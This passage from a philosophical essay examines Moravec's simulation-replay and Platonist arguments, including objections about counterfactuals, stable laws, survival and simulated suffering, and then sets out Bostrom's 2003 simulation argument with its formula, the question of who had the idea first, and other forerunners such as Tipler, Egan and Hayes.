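Moravec would do better to ask why responses that never occur should affect what anyone feels. Chalmers mentions an argument of this kind by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. If a connection matters only in a case that never arises, blocking it leaves the machine doing exactly what it would have done anyway, so it is doubtful that its experience could change. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's theorem, according to which every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited time. If the trace is enough for experience, minds are everywhere. The other possibility is that computation alone never produces a mind. Moravec rejects this because materialist accounts of how intelligence evolved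 suggest to him roughly how machines could acquire it too. He adds that conscious computers need no mysterious extra ingredient, but a theory that puts a mind in every rock is not obviously more economical.

Moravec's final defense is Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anything physical embodies them. He extends it to whole worlds and minds. On this view a computer, like a telescope, only lets us see people who exist anyway, so it no longer matters which computations a rock implements. But Moravec used the rock to argue for Platonism in the first place. If Chalmers is right that the rock runs nothing of interest, Moravec needs another argument. It would have to persuade even people who believe that numbers exist, since they may well doubt that a mathematical description of a toothache involves any actual pain.

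### Why the laws of physics hold

If all possible worlds are real, some of them have been exactly like ours until now and will lose gravity in the next minute. Moravec has to explain why we do not expect to be in one. He points out that we come across the number 5 more often than 53,783,425,456, because the longer number needs eleven specific digits. If each digit has one chance in ten, the short number is ten billion times as likely. In the same way, we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that contain us, and a world that suddenly loses gravity is less simple because it needs an extra rule.

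In *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes* (1999), a message to a mailing list, Moravec puts this in terms of information. The collection of all universes takes no information to specify, like the library of all books, but we should expect to be in a universe that needs as little as possible to explain us. This would account for the size and age of ours. Describing a brain outright takes 10^15 bits by his estimate. The laws of physics might fit into a few thousand, and we could then point to one place and moment in the visible universe with fewer than a thousand more. (If the laws leave anything to chance, we must also add how the relevant chance events turned out, and nobody knows how long that list would be.)

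The idea is attractive, but the comparison with numbers assumes that something picks digits one at a time, and Moravec names nothing that picks worlds. For every simple world there are infinitely many complicated ones with people like us in them. If all are equally real and we give each the same weight, we have no reason to expect ours to be simple. Moravec must therefore give simple worlds more weight, but he does not say what this weight is or how simple worlds can have more of it while being no more real than the others.

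### Surviving death

Moravec holds that while we live, the simplest way for our consciousness to continue is for our cells to keep obeying the laws they evolved under. When the brain fails, those laws no longer produce a mind, and he holds that we then find ourselves in the next simplest world that can host us. He says he cannot guess what that world is like, but wonders about a new body, a dreamlike world with psychological laws instead of physical ones, or a reconstruction in the mind of a superintelligent successor, in which case we would enter a replay by dying.

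His reason is that we always find ourselves in worlds where we exist. This is true, but only in the sense that nobody observes his own absence, and it doesn't follow that everybody goes on observing. To reach that conclusion, Moravec has to leave out the worlds where a person dies and nothing follows, although these are simpler than the ones with an afterlife and should have most of the weight. Many people also die gradually. At each stage of a long decline, the laws of physics allow a continuation with slightly less of a mind than before, so the simplest continuation may reduce the mind to almost nothing without breaking those laws.

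Moravec used a related idea in *Mind Children*, according to *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog. Suppose a new particle accelerator fails every time someone tries to switch it on. The reason may be that a working accelerator would destroy the Earth. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the world. People would survive only in branches where the machine broke down, so they would see one failure after another.

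The post estimates that 30 unrelated failures in a row would make this kind of explanation more likely than not. For example, if ordinary faults stop half of all attempts, the chance of 30 failures in a row is about one in a billion, so seeing them would raise an explanation first given a one-in-a-billion chance to even odds.

This calculation assumes that the survivors were bound to see failures. However, the branches with 30 breakdowns make up the same tiny share of the total whether or not the accelerator is deadly, so someone who goes by that share can't learn from the breakdowns whether it is. Supporters of many worlds disagree about this. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* lists Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace among those who deny that the theory gives anyone a reason to expect survival. The accelerator argument is still more modest than Moravec's afterlife,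 which has no comparable theory behind it, because the same laws hold in every branch and quantum mechanics specifies each branch's weight.

### Suffering in a sealed simulation

Moravec accepts that if a simulation only shows us a world that exists anyway, running it does not create the suffering inside. He writes that people who build realistic simulations of individuals in agony "are not necessarily more wicked than authors of fiction with distressed characters", and he says the same of people who build secure physical enclosures that hold such individuals.

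He does count the effects of simulated cruelty on the outside world. Watching it may warp the viewers, and tortured minds might escape into data networks or physical bodies. He considers cruelty to people in the street worse than cruelty in a video game because its consequences spread and can't be reversed. For the same reason, he takes mistreatment in a detailed simulation more seriously than mistreatment in a novel. In his view the victims are equally real in both, but the simulation is more likely to harm our own future.

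A locked cellar is a secure physical enclosure, and if a prisoner's pain there matters only through what might get out, then a torturer who leaves no trace and forgets the whole thing has done nothing worse than write an unhappy story. Most of us are surer that this is false than we are of any step in the argument from the clock to Platonism, so we can fairly reject one of those steps. Moravec answers that each of us selects, through our choices, the world we must then live in. That gives the torturer a reason to care about where he ends up, but it doesn't account for the prisoner's pain.

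Many-worlds physics raises a similar worry, since a person who decides to do the right thing may decide otherwise in another branch. *Morality and Many Worlds* (Finney, 2002) describes a Greg Egan story about a quantum computer that runs a mind so that each decision goes only one way. On Moravec's view, the computer would be pointless because the other decisions exist whether or not any physical mind makes them.

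### Analysis: do the replays still count?

Moravec does not compare his two views in these essays, so the conflict between them is inferred from what he wrote. *Pigs in Cyberspace* argues that we are probably in a replay because replays outnumber the original history. With N replays, the probability is N/(N + 1). On the later view, running a replay adds nobody to the people who exist, because our lives exist whether later minds replay them a trillion times or never. The number of replays therefore does not obviously affect whether we are likely to be in one. Counting interpretations does not give a probability either, because on this view any rock can be interpreted as infinitely many original histories and infinitely many replays, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

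Part of the problem predates Moravec's Platonism. In 1986 he compared a person to a sentence that remains one sentence even when it appears in a thousand books. By that standard, 10^13 perfectly accurate replays contain the same people as the original history, not 10^13 times as many, and only altered replays would add anyone.

The 1998 essay does describe one way a replay could matter. Moravec reports that the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler suggest that a mind filling a collapsing universe will recall every moment of the past, and that this recall makes our universe real. But a world whose inhabitants interpret themselves should not need to be recalled to be real. Since 1998, astronomers have also found strong evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which counts against a collapse.

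The weights that Moravec needs for stable laws offer a better repair. Suppose a life has more weight when a shorter description is enough to locate it. Locating a rock-mind takes a table as long as its whole history, so it gets almost no weight. Locating a replay on a working computer in a lawful universe takes only the laws and an address. A million replays provide a million addresses, so more replays mean more weight, which restores something like N/(N + 1). But by the same rule, someone who runs a sealed simulation of a person in agony adds weight to that agony. Moravec could keep his claim that we are almost certainly in a replay, but he could no longer say that the builder merely looks on.

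## What Bostrom's 2003 argument added, and the question of priority

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom avoids the counting problem that Moravec's Platonism creates by counting only the people in simulations that somebody actually runs. He also assumes less about minds. He needs only the claim that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example synapse by synapse, and not a rule for when a rock or a clock contains a person. He leaves open whether civilizations last long enough to run replays and whether they then want to, both of which Moravec treated as more or less settled.

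### Counting civilizations

Bostrom's word for a replay of the whole mental history of humankind is "ancestor-simulation". He calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that we can already show to be physically possible. His argument uses four quantities:

- **f_P** is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to reach the posthuman stage.
- **f_I** is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that have some members with the interest and the means.
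- **N_I** is the average number of ancestor-simulations that each interested civilization runs.
- **H** is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.

Averaged over all civilizations, each one contributes H unsimulated people and f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones. H cancels, and the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

f_sim = f_P·f_I·N_I / (f_P·f_I·N_I + 1).

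Suppose that 100 of 1,000 civilizations become posthuman, 10 of these are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and each of the 10 runs a million. There are then ten million simulated histories and 1,000 original ones, so 99.99 percent of people are simulated.

Bostrom thinks N_I is far larger than a million. Moravec's storage figures left open how long a replay would take, and Bostrom fills this gap with an estimate of processing speed. He borrows a rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. To estimate the operations needed for one ancestor-simulation, he multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He expects the surroundings to add little. He gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but multiplying his factors gives 15 times as much, 1.5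 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37. Even at the top of the corrected range, one such computer could run almost 70,000 ancestor-simulations per second, or about two trillion a year.

If N_I is that large, the formula leaves only three possibilities, of which at least one must be true:

1. f_P is close to zero, so almost no civilization reaches the posthuman stage.
2. f_I is close to zero, so almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
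3. f_sim is close to one, so almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

This is because f_sim, the simulated share, can be small only if f_P·f_I is small enough to offset a huge N_I. The table shows f_sim for two values of N_I.

| f_P·f_I | N_I = 10^6 | N_I = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | all but one in a trillion |
| 10^-5 | 0.91 | 0.9999999 |
| 10^-8 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 10^-14 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |

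With a million simulations per interested civilization, a product of 10^-8 makes us 99 percent likely to be unsimulated. At least one of the two fractions must then be about one in ten thousand or less. A product of 10^-5 is also tiny, but it leaves 91 percent of people simulated, so the first and third propositions can both be true. Even if nearly all civilizations destroy themselves, most people could still be simulated unless the survivors are too rare to run enough simulations.

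The formula assumes that civilizations have the same average population whether or not they go on to run simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, show that this is a mistake, because most people could be unsimulated if civilizations that never run simulations are vastly more populous. They repair the argument by assuming that the difference is not astronomical, or by comparing only people at our own stage of history. According to *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, both repairs contain errors, and the corrected versions are much less impressive. Moravec's simpler count does not have the original flaw, because it compares one history with replays of that history.

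### From a share of people to a degree of belief

The formula gives a fact about populations. To turn it into a belief about ourselves, Bostrom uses a restricted form of the indifference principle, which he calls bland. If you know that a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x:

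Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

Bostrom compares the chance that you are simulated to the chance that you carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effect. If 30 percent of people carry it and you have never had your genes sequenced, you should think it 30 percent likely that you do. This holds even if carriers have different minds and experiences from everyone else, as long as nothing in those experiences is a clue to who carries it. He adds that as the simulated share of people rises from 98 percent to 99, then to 99.9 and so on, your credence that you are simulated should approach certainty, because if everyone were simulated you could deduce that you were.

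The principle covers only which observer you are. It does not require you to divide your belief evenly among theories about the world whenever you lack evidence, which is notoriously unreliable. For instance, if you know only that a cube's sides are at most two centimeters long, spreading your belief evenly over lengths gives a one-half chance that they are under one centimeter, while spreading it evenly over volumes gives one eighth.

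This restriction separates two kinds of doubt. Suppose we know that half of all civilizations become posthuman and that each of these runs a million ancestor-simulations. Then f_sim is 500,000/500,001, and we should be almost sure that we are simulated. Moravec's "at least 50 percent" expresses a different kind of doubt, about whether his forecast is right, and the bland principle alone does not turn that into near certainty. Bostrom's (2001) draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* stated the first and third propositions in its conclusion as probabilities. In the published conclusion all three concern fractions, which makes it easier to distinguish the two kinds of doubt.

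We therefore cannot use the principle to determine which of the three propositions is true. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence "roughly evenly" among them, which would make the simulation hypothesis about one-third likely. That is a judgment about how little we know, and his principle does not support it. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, attributes a figure of about 20 percent to him in 2005. By 2025 he preferred not to give a number, partly because it might suggest more precision than he has.

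### Moravec's argument inside the formula

If f_P and f_I are both 1, Bostrom's formula becomes N/(N + 1), the share implied by Moravec's remark about many re-creations and one original. Moravec never wrote down these fractions, but he reasoned as if both were 1. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he states that space will belong to the machines and infers from their power that they will replay our history. He expressed doubt about his forecast in the 1995 interview, but did not factor that doubt into his count.

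Setting f_P to 1 also means counting the robots as part of our civilization. Bostrom sometimes states his first proposition as the extinction of the human species before the posthuman stage. In Moravec's future, humans may well die out first, leaving the machines to run the replays. Moravec told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and that their arrival would no more be our extinction than a new generation of children is the extinction of their parents. Counting the robots this way is right here because the number of simulated people does not depend on whether the simulators are biological.

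Moravec didn't need either fraction to be close to 1. His storage figures leave so much room that ordinary bad luck among civilizations would hardly change his result. But he needed to rule out causes that would stop nearly every civilization from running simulations, and Bostrom names several. A dangerous technology, such as self-replicating machines that feed on dirt and organic matter, might destroy almost every civilization that discovers it. Posthumans might stop wanting ancestor-simulations because they can get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centers directly. A widespread moral objection would not be enough without an enforced ban, since one wealthy dissenter could run a great many simulations.

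*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* contains a more unusual reason to think f_I is tiny. A civilization that might itself be simulated takes a risk when it runs simulations, because their inhabitants may go on to run simulations of their own. Eventually the load could exceed what the outermost computer can carry, or people further out might foresee this and shut the simulation down. Each civilization therefore has a selfish reason not to run simulations, whatever the others do.

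That is a real gap in Moravec's case, but it probably doesn't bring f_I down far enough. Simulators can end a replay before the people in it build powerful computers, and Bostrom expects them to do so if computing power is short. Moravec's superminds would already be using all the matter they could reach for computing, so a replay would add very little to the load, if anyone outside were watching it. A few reckless civilizations would also be enough to make most people simulated. If every civilization became posthuman, and only one in ten thousand ignored the danger and ran a million ancestor-simulations each, 99 percent of people would still be simulated.

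Moravec asserts the third proposition. Bostrom's argument doesn't contradict him, but he needs reasons for rejecting the first two, and "sheer power" supports only the claim that N_I is large. Bostrom aimed his 2001 draft at what he called the "transhumanist dogma" that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor-simulations. He argued that this was false unless we are already in a simulation. Moravec had accepted both the forecast and its consequence, so he was one of the few people with that outlook whose views were consistent with the argument.

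They also disagree about whether evidence can help. In 1992 Moravec wrote that we have no way to tell which kind of world we are in. Bostrom agrees that we can't easily test for it, but he points out in his 2025 FAQ that simulators could make a window pop up in front of us with an announcement. More realistically, anything we learn about the first two propositions also bears on the third. If our civilization came close to technological maturity without meeting any serious danger, the first proposition would become less likely and the simulation hypothesis more likely. If we ran ancestor-simulations ourselves, he thinks we would have to conclude that we are in one.

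### What Bostrom cites Moravec for

Bostrom cites Moravec twice in the 2003 paper. He lists *Robot*, along with books by Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil and one of his own papers, among works arguing that computers may have conscious minds within a few decades. He cites *Mind Children* for the estimate that a brain performs about 10^14 operations per second. He does not credit Moravec with the idea that we might be simulated or include him among the people he thanks. The 2001 draft contains the same two citations.

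The number is Moravec's, but it comes from the wrong book. In *After Life*, his 1989 adaptation of *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10^13 instructions per second. He raised the estimate later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled up from the retina by volume alone and got 10^14. He used the same figure in *Robot*. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec confirms the change from ten trillion to a hundred trillion. (He recalls scaling the earlier estimate by neuron count, which is not quite what he did.)

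A factor of ten makes no difference to the argument, because its margin is so large. It matters more that the estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, as in the case of the robot surgeon, is for matching what the brain does, not for copying its tissue. Moravec explained in 1998 that this works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. But Bostrom's premise about consciousness is safest for simulations that copy the brain synapse by synapse. For those, his other estimate of 10^16 to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is the better guide. The argument still holds with that estimate, since the figure of two trillion ancestor-simulations a year already assumes the top of the range.

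### Who had the idea first

In August 2007 Charles Platt, who had interviewed Moravec twelve years earlier, protested on the website Boing Boing that Bostrom was getting credit for Moravec's idea. He wrote in *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation* that the concept was "identical", including the argument that we are more likely to be in one of many copies than in the single original. The interview does contain that argument, but "identical" is an overstatement, because the interview has nothing like the fractions f_P and f_I, the three-way conclusion or the defense of the indifference principle.

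Bostrom's account of how he found the argument, given in 2008 and repeated almost word for word in the 2025 FAQ, does not mention Moravec. He says that his doctorate on probability and beliefs about one's own place in the world, together with years of separate thinking about future technology, left him only one step from the simulation argument. For a couple of years he tried a rough version on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences, and they found it mildly interesting. Then, while he was a lecturer at Yale, he saw on the way to the gym how to make it rigorous. He had the structure by the end of his workout and went to his office to write it up.

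A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How did Nick Bostrom come up with the “Simulation argument”?*, considers whether this account is complete. One commenter thinks that Bostrom, who knew Moravec's work well, probably came across the idea, forgot it, and later mistook it for his own, an honest error that psychologists call cryptomnesia. The original poster replied that Bostrom may well never have seen the 1995 interview, and that a search of *Mind Children* for "simulation" had turned up no explicit suggestion that we live in one. The poster still found Bostrom's account misleading because it implies that the idea began with him.

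That search missed a relevant story from *Mind Children*, which Hayes (1999) retells in *Computational Creationism*, a column for *American Scientist*. Conscious creatures called Cellticks evolve inside a computer running the Game of Life. They notice rare violations of their world's rules, use these to work out how the computer is built, and spell out a message to their programmer on the screen. The programmer gives them cameras and a mobile body, and together they set out to look for a level of reality beyond the programmer's universe. So *Mind Children*, which Bostrom cites, does raise the possibility that a world like ours is somebody's program. But Hayes's retelling contains no count of copies and no conclusion that we are probably living in such a program. *Robot*, which Bostrom also cites, has a chapter on simulated worlds.

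Bostrom could also have picked up the idea in conversation. *Extropy*, which printed *Pigs in Cyberspace*, was a small magazine for people interested in the far future of technology. Robin Hanson and Hal Finney, whom Bostrom thanks in his paper, both wrote for it in the early 1990s. This suggests a way the idea might have reached him, but it is not evidence that it did.

Moravec asserted in 1992 that we are almost certainly in a replay, and in 1995 he gave the statistical reason in print, comparing many copies with one original. Bostrom dates his first version to May 2001, so Moravec came first with both the claim and the comparison. The dates don't show whether Bostrom had read either text, and his citations show only that he knew of two of Moravec's books by 2001. His own account doesn't prove independence either, since he could have left out something he had honestly forgotten reading.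 It would be fair to credit Moravec with the statistical argument for the simulation hypothesis and Bostrom with the three-way argument, without claiming to know how much Bostrom's argument owes to Moravec's.

### Other forerunners

Several other writers came close to the idea in the 1990s. The physicist Frank Tipler, in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), predicted that minds near the end of a collapsing universe would have unlimited computing power and would use it to bring back everyone who had ever lived. This resembles Moravec's replays, but Tipler promised his readers a future resurrection and did not argue from the number of copies that they were probably already living in it.

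Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) has more in common with Moravec's later work on interpretation. In the story, a computer runs a copy of a man's mind with its moments scattered and out of order, and the copy notices nothing. The man concludes that a mind could piece itself together from dust anywhere in the universe. Egan did not estimate the probability that his readers were simulated.

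Hayes did reason about probability, and came closer to Bostrom than either of them. He pictured a tower of worlds, each simulated in the one above, and proposed a "computational Copernican principle" that our world is unlikely to be at the very top or bottom of the tower, just as the Earth is unlikely to be at the center of the universe. Because we have not created any simulated civilizations, we would have to be at the bottom. Hayes thought this improbable and inferred that we are probably real, though he added that if we ever built a rich enough simulated world, we might have to conclude that we were simulated ourselves. Bostrom later drew much the same conclusion about running ancestor-simulations. But Hayes's argument that we are probably real doesn't work, because if each world runs many others, the tower branches like a tree and most of its worlds are at the bottom. If every world runs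 ten others, for three levels below the original, 1,000 of the 1,111 worlds are on the lowest level and run no simulations.

Robin Hanson and Barry Dainton, who sometimes appear in lists of forerunners, were responding to Bostrom. Hanson published *How to Live in a Simulation* in 2001, before Bostrom's paper appeared, but Bostrom notes that a privately circulated draft of his own paper had prompted Hanson to write. Hanson asks how we should behave if we might be living in a simulation. He suggests, for example, living more for today and being entertaining, in case the simulators lose interest. Bostrom thinks such considerations may be sound but are weak, and that others partly cancel them out.

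In *Innocence Lost* (2002), the philosopher Dainton tried to free Bostrom's argument from the premise that computers can be conscious. Even if they can't, a later civilization could feed artificial experiences to living brains, and the people who had those experiences might still outnumber those leading ordinary lives. Living brains need far more matter and upkeep than stored programs, so the numbers would be much smaller than Moravec's or Bostrom's. But they would only have to exceed the number of people in original histories, and a civilization with a galaxy's resources could manage that.
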